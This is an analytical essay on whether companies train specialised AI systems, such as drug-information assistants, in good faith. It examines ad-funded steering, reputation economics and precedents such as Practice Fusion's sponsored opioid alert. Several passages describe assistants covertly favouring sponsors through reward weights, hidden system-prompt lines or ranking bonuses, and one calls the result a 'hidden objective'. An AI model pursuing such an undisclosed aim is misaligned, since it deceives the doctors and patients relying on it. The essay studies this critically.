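# Can companies be trusted to train specialised AI systems in good faith?

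## What would it mean to train a specialised AI in good faith?

A specialised AI system is one that a company has trained, fine-tuned or configured for one job or field. Some are small statistical models that make a single prediction. Others combine a general model, like those behind ChatGPT, with the company's own data and instructions. OpenEvidence, a chatbot for American doctors, answers clinical questions from medical journals. nH Predict, a tool from a subsidiary of the insurance group UnitedHealth, estimates how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. Workday's software helps employers screen job applicants, and Amazon's Rufus answers shoppers' questions about what to buy.

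Specialising can make a system better at its job. Ida Sim, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, told reporters that medical chatbots are less prone to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and more likely to base their answers on peer-reviewed research, according to the broadcaster KION. But the people who rely on such a system often cannot judge its quality, even after using it. Economists call this kind of product a credence good. If a doctor prescribes the drug an assistant suggested and the patient recovers, the doctor still does not know whether a drug at a tenth of the price would have worked as well.

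Suppose a company offers doctors a drug-information assistant that answers questions about their patients by searching the medical literature, and gives references. Doctors pay nothing, because drug manufacturers buy advertising on the page. The company tells doctors that the assistant exists to help them find the best treatment for the patient.

This resembles a real business, OpenEvidence, which is free to licensed clinicians and funded by advertising from drug and device companies. About 650,000 American physicians use it, roughly two-thirds of the total, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). The adverts appear alongside relevant content and bring in about $150 million a year, according to an estimate in EMARKETER's *OpenEvidence doubles in value as AI heats up physicians’ medical search*. The misconduct imagined below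 is the invented assistant's and is not an accusation against OpenEvidence.

A company has a conflict of interest when it gains from an output that is worse for the person relying on it. The invented company has one because an advertiser has a reason to renew if doctors prescribe more of its drug. A company can have this conflict without acting on it by steering, which means shaping a system's output so that people choose what earns the company or a sponsor more.

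### Where revenue can enter

The company would probably start from a base model, a large model that another firm has already trained on general text. Cost is the obvious commercial pressure on that choice. OpenEvidence reported nearly 27 million clinical encounters for April 2026, so saving one cent on each would come to about $270,000 a month. A company may accept a cheaper model that makes more mistakes, and nobody outside the company will know what the more expensive model would have answered.

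Next the company selects data, which for a drug assistant means journal articles, official drug labels, treatment guidelines and perhaps material from manufacturers. Journals charge for licences, while manufacturers will supply their own material for free, so a tight budget can bias the collection towards manufacturers' material before anyone has thought about advertisers.

The next step is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples or rewards to fit it to a job. With examples, the company shows the model thousands of questions with sample answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its own answers resemble the samples. If the people who write the samples habitually use a brand name where a generic name would do, the model will too.

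Fine-tuning can also use a reward signal. The model produces several answers to a question, each answer gets a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The company chooses what the score counts. Suppose it uses r = q + λm, where q is the doctor's rating of the answer, m is the advertising income the answer brings in, and λ is the weight given to income. If λ is zero, only the rating counts. If λ is large, the assistant recommends sponsors' drugs to patients whom they plainly do not suit, and doctors notice and leave. A small λ is more troubling, because the sponsor's drug then wins only when the difference in rating is smaller than λ times the difference in income. In those cases both drugs are defensible, and no reader could call either answer wrong.

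Real companies do include money in such formulas, sometimes without harming anyone. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a UnitedHealthcare model that sorted treatment requests into those the insurer could approve automatically and those that needed human review. One of its weights was the money the company would save by automating an approval instead of paying a reviewer, and that weight, taken alone, favours the patient.

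The easiest place for a company to intervene is the system prompt, the standing instructions that it gives a model and that the user normally does not see. For example, a single line could instruct the model to name the sponsor's drug first when two drugs suit the patient equally. An employee can add or delete that line in a minute without changing the model itself.

Last, many specialised systems look things up before they answer. Travis Zack, OpenEvidence's chief medical officer, described the company's founding idea as "information retrieval" in Healthcare Brew's *OpenEvidence offers ‘ChatGPT for doctors’ and learns only from verified medical journals* (2025). A search program ranks the available documents by relevance and passes the top few to the model, which writes its answer from them. Suppose an independent comparison of two drugs scores 0.81 for relevance, a sponsor's own trial scores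 0.79, and only one can be passed to the model. A bonus of 0.03 for sponsors' studies would put the sponsor's trial first. Every sentence the doctor reads would still be true, because the model would summarise that trial accurately and cite it correctly.

### Payer, user and affected person

So far "the doctor" has stood for everyone the assistant ought to help, which is too simple. The payer is the party whose money supports a system (for the drug assistant, the advertiser), the user is the person who operates it (the doctor), and the affected person is the one its output is about (the patient).

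nH Predict shows why it matters to keep them apart. It works within Medicare Advantage, the scheme in which private insurers provide the health cover that the American government guarantees to older people. The insurer receives a set payment per member, so whatever it does not spend on care it keeps. Senate staff put the average nursing-facility stay in 2022 at about $14,650 and thirty days of care at home at about $1,907, using the government's own rates, which private insurers can renegotiate. The payer is the insurer. The user is a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, at the subsidiary naviHealth. The affected person is the patient in the nursing facility, who never touches the tool.

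The tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others (Potter, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, 2026). UnitedHealth Group describes it as a planning aid in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). According to the company, coordinators use the tool's estimate to arrange home care or safety equipment in time, and to help set dates for reviewing whether the patient still qualifies. Coordinators may approve further care, but only physicians may refuse it, and they do so without relying on the tool. Patients and families suing the company allege that the tool in fact took the physicians' place, and no court has yet ruled on whether it did. Senate staff cite one patient for whom the tool projected 16.6 days of care and whose coverage, according to the patient's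 lawyer, naviHealth ended on the seventeenth day. Potter reports that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the projected length.

Suppose the forecast is as good as anyone could wish, so that half of all similar patients are ready to leave before the predicted day and half after it. It is then very useful to the insurer, the coordinator and the patient for planning a discharge. But if the insurer stops paying on that day, payment ends too early for every patient in the slower half, and the insurer saves money on each of them. The model then benefits the insurer at those patients' expense without having made an error.

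Senate staff found that when the insurer CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" of hospital admissions, the company concluded that the model threatened profits by approving too many cases that CVS thought it should deny. In internal documents, CVS classed these approvals as mistakes, but whether they were depends on whose interests the model was meant to serve.

### Good faith and competence

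A company acts in good faith, as the term is used here, when it tries to serve the purpose it has told users about, discloses its conflicts of interest and does not hide faults it knows of. Whether a company meets this definition depends largely on what it told people. In the nH Predict lawsuit, for example, most of the claims are no longer part of the case, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) describes what remains as a question of whether the insurer kept to its written statement that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. An insurer that openly sold a tool as a way to cut costs could meet the definition and still leave patients worse off.

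Good faith is also different from competence. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that companies behind conversational AI should have the duties of a fiduciary, someone such as a lawyer or trustee whom the law requires to act for another. Erickson grants that fiduciaries make honest mistakes. A company can mean well and still build a bad drug assistant, or be skilled enough to build one that steers doctors so subtly that they rate it highly.

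Good faith requires less than a duty of loyalty, the legal obligation to put another person's interests before one's own. Erickson would have a company disclose a conflict, remove it or decline to answer. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, sets a stricter standard. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture she profits from breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgement made under that conflict. By the same reasoning, a company must eliminate the conflict, prevent it from affecting decisions about users, or stop the activity. An advertising-funded drug assistant that tells doctors plainly who pays, and keeps advertising income out of its training and ranking, could satisfy the definition of good faith. Whether it meets Lange's standard depends on how solid that separation is. Lange's argument is strongest for assistants that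 people come to depend on over months, and weaker for a tool that someone consults once.

Suppose the assistant recommends a sponsor's brand-name drug to a patient when a cheap generic would work just as well. Here are three ways this could have happened.

It may be an honest error. The company's collection lacks a recent trial in which the generic did well, and nobody noticed the gap.

Or the company trained the assistant on a measure that nobody examined. Engineers rewarded answers that doctors spent more time on, because time is easy to record. Answers about heavily promoted drugs happened to be longer and more detailed, so doctors spent more time on them, and training produced more answers like them, although nobody intended to favour sponsors.

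Or it is deliberate steering, where a manager asked for the bonus in the ranking or for a small λ in the reward. In the second case, training has given the model a hidden objective, an aim it pursues without disclosing it.

The unexamined measure is the hard case to judge. Lange treats a satisfaction score that tracks users' interests badly as incompetence at first, and as disloyalty once the company knows about the fault and leaves it alone because fixing it would reduce engagement. Lange considers measures tied directly to keeping users or earning money from them a conflict of interest from the start, whatever the engineers intended. Lange also holds that a company has a duty to find out about harm it is in a position to detect. That seems right for the drug assistant. Ignorance is a fair excuse in the first months, but a poor one after the measure has brought in money for several years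 without anyone examining it.

The doctor sees the same recommendation in all three cases, and so does a researcher with black-box access, who can send the system inputs and read its outputs but cannot see its weights, training data or instructions. Thousands of test questions could establish that the assistant favours sponsors' drugs, but not why. Manufacturers pay for many drug trials, so an honest search of the literature may also turn up more about their products. Favouring sponsors' drugs need not lead to bad treatment, either. In an experiment reported by Shryock (2026) in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, a labelled advert raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The answers still complied with treatment guidelines, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French account of the same study.

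The three cases differ in what people inside the company knew and wanted, and emails, design documents and records of changes contain evidence of this. The Minnesota court took much the same approach. In March 2026 it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, its development goals, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and any savings the company projected on care after hospital. It did not order the company to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code, which it did not consider relevant to the breach-of-contract claims. How a company responds when someone points out a fault is also evidence. A company that promptly gives up a profitable measure gives outsiders some evidence of its motives, because doing so costs it much more than correcting a missing trial.

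### Trust, trustworthiness and verification

Trust is an attitude, in this case the doctor's willingness to act on an answer without checking it. Trustworthiness is a property of the company, which has it if it acts in good faith and is competent enough for the job. A company can have either one without the other. That two-thirds of American doctors use OpenEvidence is good evidence that they trust it, or at least find it handy, but little evidence that they should. Adoption may soon be even weaker evidence of trustworthiness. In December 2026 Hughes reported, in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (2026), that the company was offering hospitals free deployment across their whole systems, and a doctor who finds the tool already installed may assume that somebody else has vetted it.

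Verification is evidence that reduces the need for trust. Lange points out that users cannot produce this evidence themselves, since they have no access to a developer's training data or evaluation procedures. Under self-governance, where a company or industry sets and enforces its own rules, the evidence comes from the party with the conflict of interest. Independent evaluation is testing by people the developer does not control, and for the drug assistant it could measure bias towards sponsors. An audit is a structured check of a company's claims and practices against a standard, by an outside party with access to non-public information. An auditor could therefore read the ranking code and look for the bonus. Even then, the doctor has to trust the company between inspections, because an employee can rewrite the system prompt after the auditor leaves.

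## Do commercial incentives favour serving users or steering them?

Between inspections, a company's conduct depends a good deal on how much money it could earn by steering its users and how much it would lose if they found out.

### The case for expecting good faith

A company that sells an AI system usually wants its customers to keep buying it. A doctor who catches a drug assistant recommending an unsuitable drug can immediately stop using it and warn colleagues. General assistants are just as easy to leave. According to Neowin's *OpenAI starts testing ads in ChatGPT in the U.S*, more than 90% of ChatGPT's users were on the free plan or the low-priced Go plan when advertising began, so few of them stood to lose much money by leaving.

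In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explain how repeat business can keep a seller honest without help from a court. They consider a firm that could secretly cut quality and keep the savings. Its customers pay somewhat more than the product costs to make, and the firm earns that margin only while they keep buying. If it cheats and they leave, it loses years of income. Money spent on a brand also discourages cheating, because a famous name is worth little after a scandal.

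Many specialised systems are sold to hospitals, banks and employers, which have staff whose job is to scrutinise sellers' claims. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that such buyers, along with insurers, auditors and investors, can push developers towards responsible behaviour. The paper values an AI investment at its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose a hospital expects a tool to save $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of $600,000, and counts each dollar of that deviation as a dollar lost. The tool is then worth $400,000 to the hospital. If an audit halves the uncertainty, the value rises to $700,000, and the seller can charge more. Insurers can add pressure by charging careless developers higher premiums. Some sellers have already offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses without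 a ceiling, to reassure buyers and keep up sales.

Rivals have a reason to look for misconduct as well. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, ran Super Bowl adverts attacking advertising in AI conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both position themselves as ad-free. Such a company would win customers by proving that a competitor's answers favour sponsors.

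OpenAI also has fairly little to gain at present. In August 2026 its adverts were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company's total revenue in 2025 was $20 billion, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. It would be foolish to endanger that revenue for the sake of the much smaller income from adverts.

These arguments are persuasive when the buyer is an expert and also suffers the harm. An insurer that buys a forecast of nursing-home stays will check that the forecast is accurate and saves money, but the patient takes no part in the purchase. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the buyer's expected return leaves out harm to other people unless somebody deliberately includes it, and they do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

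### The reputation condition

A short calculation shows how much the risk to its reputation can deter a company from steering users. Let p be the profit an honest company earns each year, and g the extra yearly profit it could earn by steering. Let q, which earlier stood for the doctor's rating, now be the chance each year that someone catches the company steering and it loses the whole business. The discount factor d is what a dollar of next year's profit is worth to the company today, so if d = 0.9, that dollar is worth ninety cents.

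An honest company's future is worth p + dp + d²p and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − d). A company that steers earns p + g this year and survives into the next with probability 1 − q, so its future is worth (p + g)/(1 − d(1 − q)). Honesty is at least as profitable when the first amount is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to:

g/p ≤ dq/(1 − d)

Suppose a company earns $100 million a year honestly and d = 0.9. If q is 0.5, the right-hand side is 4.5, so steering pays only if it brings in more than $450 million extra a year. If q is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.09, and the threshold falls to $9 million.

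The managers in those two cases may be the same people, with the same interest in profit. Suppose their conscience would also lead them to give up a fifth of the company's profit to avoid steering users. That adds 0.2 to the threshold, raising it from 0.09 to 0.29 at q = 0.01, still a small fraction of the 4.5 that a good chance of detection achieves alone. Some managers would refuse to steer users however much profit it brought, and they don't need monitoring. But customers cannot tell which kind of manager a company has, and the company can replace its managers.

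The calculation assumes that exposure destroys the business, which is often too optimistic. If a company loses only a tenth of its profit when someone catches it, and behaves honestly afterwards, the thresholds fall to a tenth of their size, 0.45 and 0.009. The loss could easily be that small where a hospital has already built the tool into its records system, or where users believe competitors are no better.

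Managers may also be short-sighted. One who expects to change jobs soon might value next year's profit half as much as this year's. With d = 0.5, the threshold is q, so a 50% chance of detection deters only gains of up to half the honest profit. A company that is short of money is in a similar position, since it may not survive long enough to benefit from its good reputation. The Next Web reports that OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026.

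Growth has the opposite effect, because the company has more future profit to lose. If both p and g grow by 5% a year, the threshold at q = 0.5 rises from 4.5 to about 8.6. Investors who value OpenAI at $852 billion are paying mostly for profits that are years away, which gives the company a reason to protect its reputation. But at q = 0.01, the same growth raises the threshold only to 0.17.

Competition does less to keep companies honest than it appears to. Rivals may raise the chance of detection, q, by exposing each other, but they also force prices down, and a company with thin profits has little to lose if it is caught steering users. When q is 0.01 and the discount factor, d, is 0.9, honest profit must be at least about eleven times the gain from steering for honesty to be the more profitable choice.

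### When customers never find out

Klein and Leffler assumed that customers discover bad quality soon after buying and tell one another, which puts q close to 1. This is untrue of credence goods, a concept Michael Darby and Edi Karni had introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). One of their examples is the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased. A seller who both diagnoses the problem and sells the cure can therefore get away with some unnecessary work, and Darby and Karni expected some fraud to persist despite competition.

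A drug assistant is in a similar position to the surgeon, and the company behind it runs especially little risk of being caught if the bias is small. Suppose an honest assistant would name the sponsor's drug in half of the cases where two drugs suit the patient equally, and steering raises this to 55%. Even a doctor who knew the honest figure would need to log about 780 such answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At twenty a month, that would take more than three years.

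Commissions increase the temptation to steer users, although there is a respectable case for them. In *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012), the economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani modelled brokers who advise customers on financial products and earn a commission from the product's provider. If customers are wary of the broker's motives, a commission can help them by giving the broker a reason to find out which product suits them. If customers naively believe that the advice is unbiased, high commissions and high prices become a way of exploiting them. Inderst and Ottaviani found that disclosure protects naive customers, while banning or capping commissions may leave advisers with too little reason to learn what suits each customer. A doctor who sees a drug company's advert beside an AI system's answer is probably wary of the advert but may scrutinise the answer less.

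A company can also come to serve its users less well because of what it can measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that strong rewards for a measurable task draw effort away from tasks that nobody measures. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they will spend less time encouraging curiosity and clear thinking, and a fixed salary may work better.

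With advertising in ChatGPT, it is far easier to measure whether an advert led to a sale than whether the user bought the right thing. OpenAI gives advertisers tools that record what people do after seeing an advert, and it cites a retailer that earned three times what it spent on adverts over 28 days. The company also tracks users' trust and the relevance of adverts.

Training can make the problem worse than it is among people. A teacher on performance pay may still care about the parts of the job that don't affect their pay, but nothing in fine-tuning protects a quality that the reward signal leaves out.

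### Whom the company has to please

How strong these temptations are depends on where the money comes from.

| Source of income | Who pays | What brings in more | What the company may be tempted to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The user, or the user's employer | Renewals | Flatter users, encourage dependence, or economise on each answer |
| Usage fees | The user, or a business building on the model | More requests and longer output | Produce long answers and unnecessary steps |
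| Advertising | Advertisers | Views, clicks or sales | Prolong conversations or favour sponsors |
| Commission | The seller of the product | Completed purchases | Recommend dearer products, or a purchase where none is needed |
| Sale to a third party | An insurer, employer or other organisation | Contracts with that organisation | Serve the buyer at the expense of the affected person |

Subscriptions come closest to rewarding good service, because the user is the one paying and can cancel. But a flat monthly fee brings in the same amount however much computing power goes into an answer, so the company gains by moving subscribers to a cheaper model if they do not notice. Usage fees remove that temptation but reward the company for padding answers. Padding is easier to detect, since the customer can see both the answer and the bill.

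Commission gives a company an incentive to recommend more expensive products. At a rate of 5%, it earns $10 on a $200 coffee machine and $6 on a $120 one. If the two machines suit the user equally well, recommending the more expensive one earns the company an extra $4 and costs the user an extra $80.

Advertising can closely resemble commission, depending on what triggers payment. OpenAI charged $60 per thousand views at launch in February 2026, according to The Next Web, and the price fell to as little as $25 within ten weeks. OpenAI then introduced payment per click, with bids of $3 to $5. At the lower price for views, one click is worth 120 to 200 views. Payment per click rewards a company for getting people to act on an advert, rather than for keeping them in conversation as payment per view does. By August, payment per click and bidding optimised for results such as sales accounted for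 most ChatGPT campaigns.

Reputation disciplines companies least when they sell an AI system to someone other than the people it is used on. A job applicant rejected by a screening tool can't take their business elsewhere, because the vendor's customer is the employer. The vendor can have an excellent reputation among employers even if applicants despise it.

Most large developers combine several of these. OpenAI lists advertising alongside consumer subscriptions, business products and usage fees. This mix gives it a reason to protect subscribers' trust, but a company with several sources of revenue can also face different temptations with different users of the same product.

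### Advertising in the main assistants in 2026

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT on adults in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear on the Free and Go plans but not on the more expensive ones, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The adverts are labelled and kept separate from the answer, and OpenAI has promised that they do not influence it. The company also kept them away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics during the test.

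Advertising in ChatGPT grew quickly. By 21 October, adverts were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The company had also begun testing AI representatives for individual brands with selected American marketers, according to The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026).

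OpenAI's advertising revenue could grow much larger. An annual rate of $1 billion from just over a billion weekly users is about a dollar per user. The Next Web reports that OpenAI projected $100 billion in advertising revenue for 2030, or about $83 per user at October 2026's 1.2 billion weekly users. If the projection is anywhere near right, advertising will become revenue that the company could not easily afford to lose.

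Other developers have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) surveys official documents as of May 2026. Microsoft's Copilot shows adverts below its answers, chooses them using the whole conversation, and adds a line explaining how they relate to it. Google places adverts above, below and, in some countries, within AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. Meta AI helps people shop, and Meta may use conversations with it to personalise adverts across its other services, but Meta's documents disclose no paid placement inside the assistant's answers. Perplexity lets Americans buy products directly and states that advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products. Anthropic has committed to keeping Claude free of adverts and unsolicited product placement.

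Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of adverts inside Google's Gemini app, xAI's Grok or the Chinese assistant DeepSeek. According to Android Central's *Google flips the script, reportedly considers putting ads in Gemini app*, Google is open to putting adverts in the Gemini app eventually but intends to focus first on AI Mode, its conversational version of search.

Google has moved adverts closer to the answers in AI Mode. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced tests in which a labelled sponsored entry can appear in a list of recommendations. Other adverts come with an explanation of the product by Google's Gemini model. Google calls this explanation independent, and it may well be independent of the advertiser, but Google earns money from the advert it accompanies.

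Google is also under pressure to sell more adverts. Growth in its search revenue slowed for a second consecutive quarter in autumn 2026, which Google attributed partly to AI Mode earning less (Southern, 2026, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*). A day later, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) described an expansion of AI Mode adverts to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions. In November, a single answer contained four sponsored placements (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*). Google had presumably planned the expansion well before the disappointing figures, so the timing is weak evidence that they caused it. But Google has a reason to keep adding adverts to AI Mode as long as it earns less than the older search product.

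Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented system that auctions places inside the text of an answer. The adverts now on the market promote particular products, which is the most visible kind of influence. Companies could also influence how an answer frames a subject, what the user does next, and what the user comes to prefer over months. Each of these is harder to detect than the one before, so q in the reputation condition falls at every step. Fear of exposure gives a company good reason to label its adverts properly, but much less reason to stop advertisers' interests from affecting what an ordinary paragraph emphasises.

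### What a limit on advertising does to free service

*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, October 2026) makes the best case that less advertising is not always better for users. In its mathematical model, a company with no competitors decides how good the answers are on each plan, how many adverts to show and what to charge. Users differ in how much they value quality. Adverts reduce that quality, because sponsorship may distort a recommendation, or because people trust the answers less and withhold private details. In one survey the paper cites, 27% of 1,000 American users of AI assistants said that adverts would make them less willing to use personalisation. But better answers also make adverts more valuable, since a company that understands what a user wants can match adverts to it.

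Without advertising, the company in this model supplies nothing useful to the half of users who value quality least. A decent cheap plan would earn little from them and would tempt better-paying customers to downgrade. Advertising can make these users worth serving. For them, the quality the company supplies is

(2v − 1)(1 − sa) + ka

or zero if that is negative. Here v is how much the user values quality, from 0 to 1, and a is the amount of advertising, also from 0 to 1. The share of quality that a full load of adverts spoils is s, and k is the advertising income from each unit of quality. Take a user with v = 0.4, and let s be 0.4 and k be 0.2. With a full load of adverts, the company supplies a quality of 0.08. If a regulator halves the permitted load, the formula gives −0.06, and the user gets nothing useful.

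OpenAI already offers a version of this trade, letting people on the free plan turn adverts off if they accept fewer messages a day.

In the model, limits on adverts can still help users. Ji and colleagues consider a case where a full load of adverts would spoil 90% of the quality. The total benefit to users is 0.0316 with no limit, 0.0417 under a complete ban, and 0.0490 with a cap at 78% of the maximum. The cap is about 18% better for users than the ban, which is still better than no limit. But where some users get nothing useful even with unlimited adverts, as happens with the milder values of s and k above, tightening the limit slightly always reduces users' total benefit.

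Adverts also affect people who pay to avoid them. The company in the model offers worse mid-range plans than a service that has only subscriptions. This makes downgrading less attractive, so the company can charge more for the same ad-free plan. Only users at the bottom of the range gain.

A competitor with a good free plan could overturn these results. The model also assumes that users know how much the adverts spoil the answers before they choose a plan, which matters more for the question of good faith. This is roughly true of a labelled advert below an answer, but not of a hidden bonus for sponsors' studies. People would then choose the plan as if sponsors had no influence on its answers, and the company would collect the sponsors' money without having to lower its price or improve its service. The model is a good argument against banning visible adverts outright, but it does not justify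 steering that users cannot see.

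## What have companies done when steering users paid?

The software company Practice Fusion is a well-documented precedent for hidden sponsorship of medical advice. It gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records and got part of its income from drug companies. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to end criminal and civil investigations, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

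### A sponsored alert in the patient's record

Medical record software often includes clinical decision support, which shows doctors alerts while they are treating a patient and suggests what to check or prescribe. Doctors had good reason to think that these alerts reflected medical guidelines. A senior Justice Department official announcing the settlement said that a vendor claiming to provide "unbiased medical information" had a duty to be honest with doctors.

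According to the law firm Covington, the alert at the centre of the case prompted the doctor to assess the patient's pain. If the pain score passed a certain level, the software showed a menu of treatments that included "Opioid Therapy". Prosecutors said Practice Fusion and its sponsor added that option without regard to whether the patient's condition called for extended-release opioids, the long-acting drugs that the sponsor sold.

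In 2020, Practice Fusion admitted that it had asked for and received kickbacks from a major opioid company in exchange for using an alert in its software to influence prescriptions. The payment, nearly $1 million according to the criminal charges, came from the opioid company's marketing department, which also helped design the alert. Practice Fusion had promoted the alert to the company as a good return on investment because doctors would prescribe more opioids. Prosecutors called the company "Pharma Co. X". Later that year, Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty to charges that included its payments to Practice Fusion.

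The rest of the case consists of allegations that Practice Fusion settled without any finding of liability. The government alleged thirteen other arrangements in which drug companies sponsored alerts to increase their sales. Practice Fusion allegedly let sponsors choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when it would appear and, in some cases, write its wording.

The government also alleged that Practice Fusion deceived the body that certified its software. Certification mattered commercially because doctors who used certified software could claim federal incentive payments. The company allegedly told the certifier that users could export a standard summary for every patient, when several versions of the software could not do this. After obtaining the certificate, it allegedly disabled the feature altogether. Even an honest application might not have exposed the sponsored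 alerts, because the certification criteria covered matters such as functions, security and access to patient information. A certifier could have checked all of them without asking who wrote the alerts.

Between 2014 and 2019, doctors wrote prescriptions after seeing alerts that sponsors had designed. The Department of Justice credits federal investigators with the case and mentions no complaint from a doctor. Covington notes that the Vermont prosecutors' office had already helped settle civil cases against two other makers of medical record software, so its familiarity with the industry probably helped.

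The $145 million also covers the thirteen other arrangements and the certification claims, so comparing it with the kickback of nearly $1 million overstates the penalty for that deal. The criminal fine for the opioid alert was $25.4 million, and the company also had to hand over the kickback. If the managers had known those penalties in advance and ignored civil claims and lost customers, the deal would still have been profitable on average if they put the chance of detection below about 4%.

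The agreement with prosecutors also required Practice Fusion to publish documents about the scheme on a website and to have an independent organisation approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it.

Practice Fusion needed a menu, a trigger and some programming to influence prescriptions, but with a language model, changing the instructions may be enough. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports an example from Isaac Kohane, a professor of bioinformatics at Harvard Medical School. A researcher gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the case of a short boy with low levels of growth hormone. The model recommended treatment when asked for a children's hormone specialist's view, but gave a scientific rationale for refusing it when asked for an insurance representative's view.

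Kohane warned that medical AI could end up serving insurers and administrators instead of patients, and said a 3% fall in authorisations across the whole system could redirect billions of dollars. The growth-hormone case is a single example, and the researcher openly told GPT-4 whose side to take. But a company could put the same instruction in a system prompt without telling anyone.

### An airline's list and a broker's cash

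A company can steer people by choosing the order of a list. American Airlines built a reservation system called Sabre and began installing it in travel agencies in 1976. Agents used it to search the flights of many airlines at once, and passengers relied on the agents to find them a suitable one. By the early 1980s, Sabre was ranking American's flights above competitors' flights that suited the traveller as well or better. United Airlines similarly favoured its own flights in a rival system, Apollo.

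The preferential display increased American's ticket sales because busy agents rarely looked far down the list. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum reported in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) that agents booked about 90% of tickets from the first screen. American did not deny the practice. Its president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the preferential display was "the competitive raison d'être for having created the system". Christian Sandvig and colleagues quote his testimony in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014).

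Competing airlines had complained about the rankings because they lost bookings with every place they dropped on the screen. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, prohibited the systems' operators from using an airline's identity to order their main displays. It also required them to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used and how they weighted each one. A federal appeals court upheld the rules in 1985. The Department of Transportation let them expire in 2004, by which time American carriers had sold their stakes in the systems and many travellers were booking online.

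Bias in Sabre was about as easy to catch as bias in any system can be. Its victims included large airlines that knew their own timetables and could count the flights listed above theirs on the same screen the agent saw. The manufacturer of a cheap generic drug cannot see the answers an assistant gives to doctors, and those answers differ with every question. It is also easier to write a neutral rule for ranking flights, which have prices and departure times, than for giving medical advice. Even for flights, the 1984 rules left some room for bias, because an airline could favour criteria that happened to suit its own timetable.

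Charles Schwab's automated investment adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, shows that customers can see a system's output and still not know the reason for it. The program divided each client's money between investments and cash. Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" set the amount of cash and that the service sought optimal returns. It advertised the service as having no advisory or hidden fees.

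Holding cash has a cost, however. Suppose a client has $100,000 in the service, including $10,000 in cash, and the other investments earn three percentage points more than the cash. Holding the cash then costs the client $300 a year, as much as a 0.3% advisory fee would.

Schwab moved the clients' cash to its own affiliated bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned on the loans and the interest it paid clients. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Schwab's own analyses had shown that holding the cash would leave clients with less money under most market conditions, for the same risk. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab did not tell clients this between March 2015 and November 2018. The SEC's head of enforcement said the amount of cash was "decided by how much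 money the company wanted to make".

Without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million and to have an independent consultant review the service's disclosures and marketing. In *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures*, the company says the SEC acknowledged in its order that Schwab had addressed the matter years earlier.

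Schwab had to give up about $52 million in profit and interest as part of the settlement, and the remaining $135 million was a penalty. If $52 million is a fair measure of the gain, a company expecting the same settlement would break even at a 28% chance of detection. At a lower chance, the practice would be profitable unless the company also expected to lose customers.

Cautious portfolios ordinarily hold some cash, so a client who noticed it on a statement could easily have found it reasonable, just as a doctor could find a sponsor's drug reasonable. The damaging evidence against Schwab was its own internal analysis. Clients had brought a class action over the same service, alleging that Schwab had breached its duty to them, but a judge in California dismissed it six days before the SEC announced its order (ThinkAdvisor, 2022). The dismissal did not clear Schwab, because judges can dismiss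 a case on legal grounds without deciding what happened. But it did mean that clients got their money through the SEC, which could examine the company's records.

### When the measure does the damage

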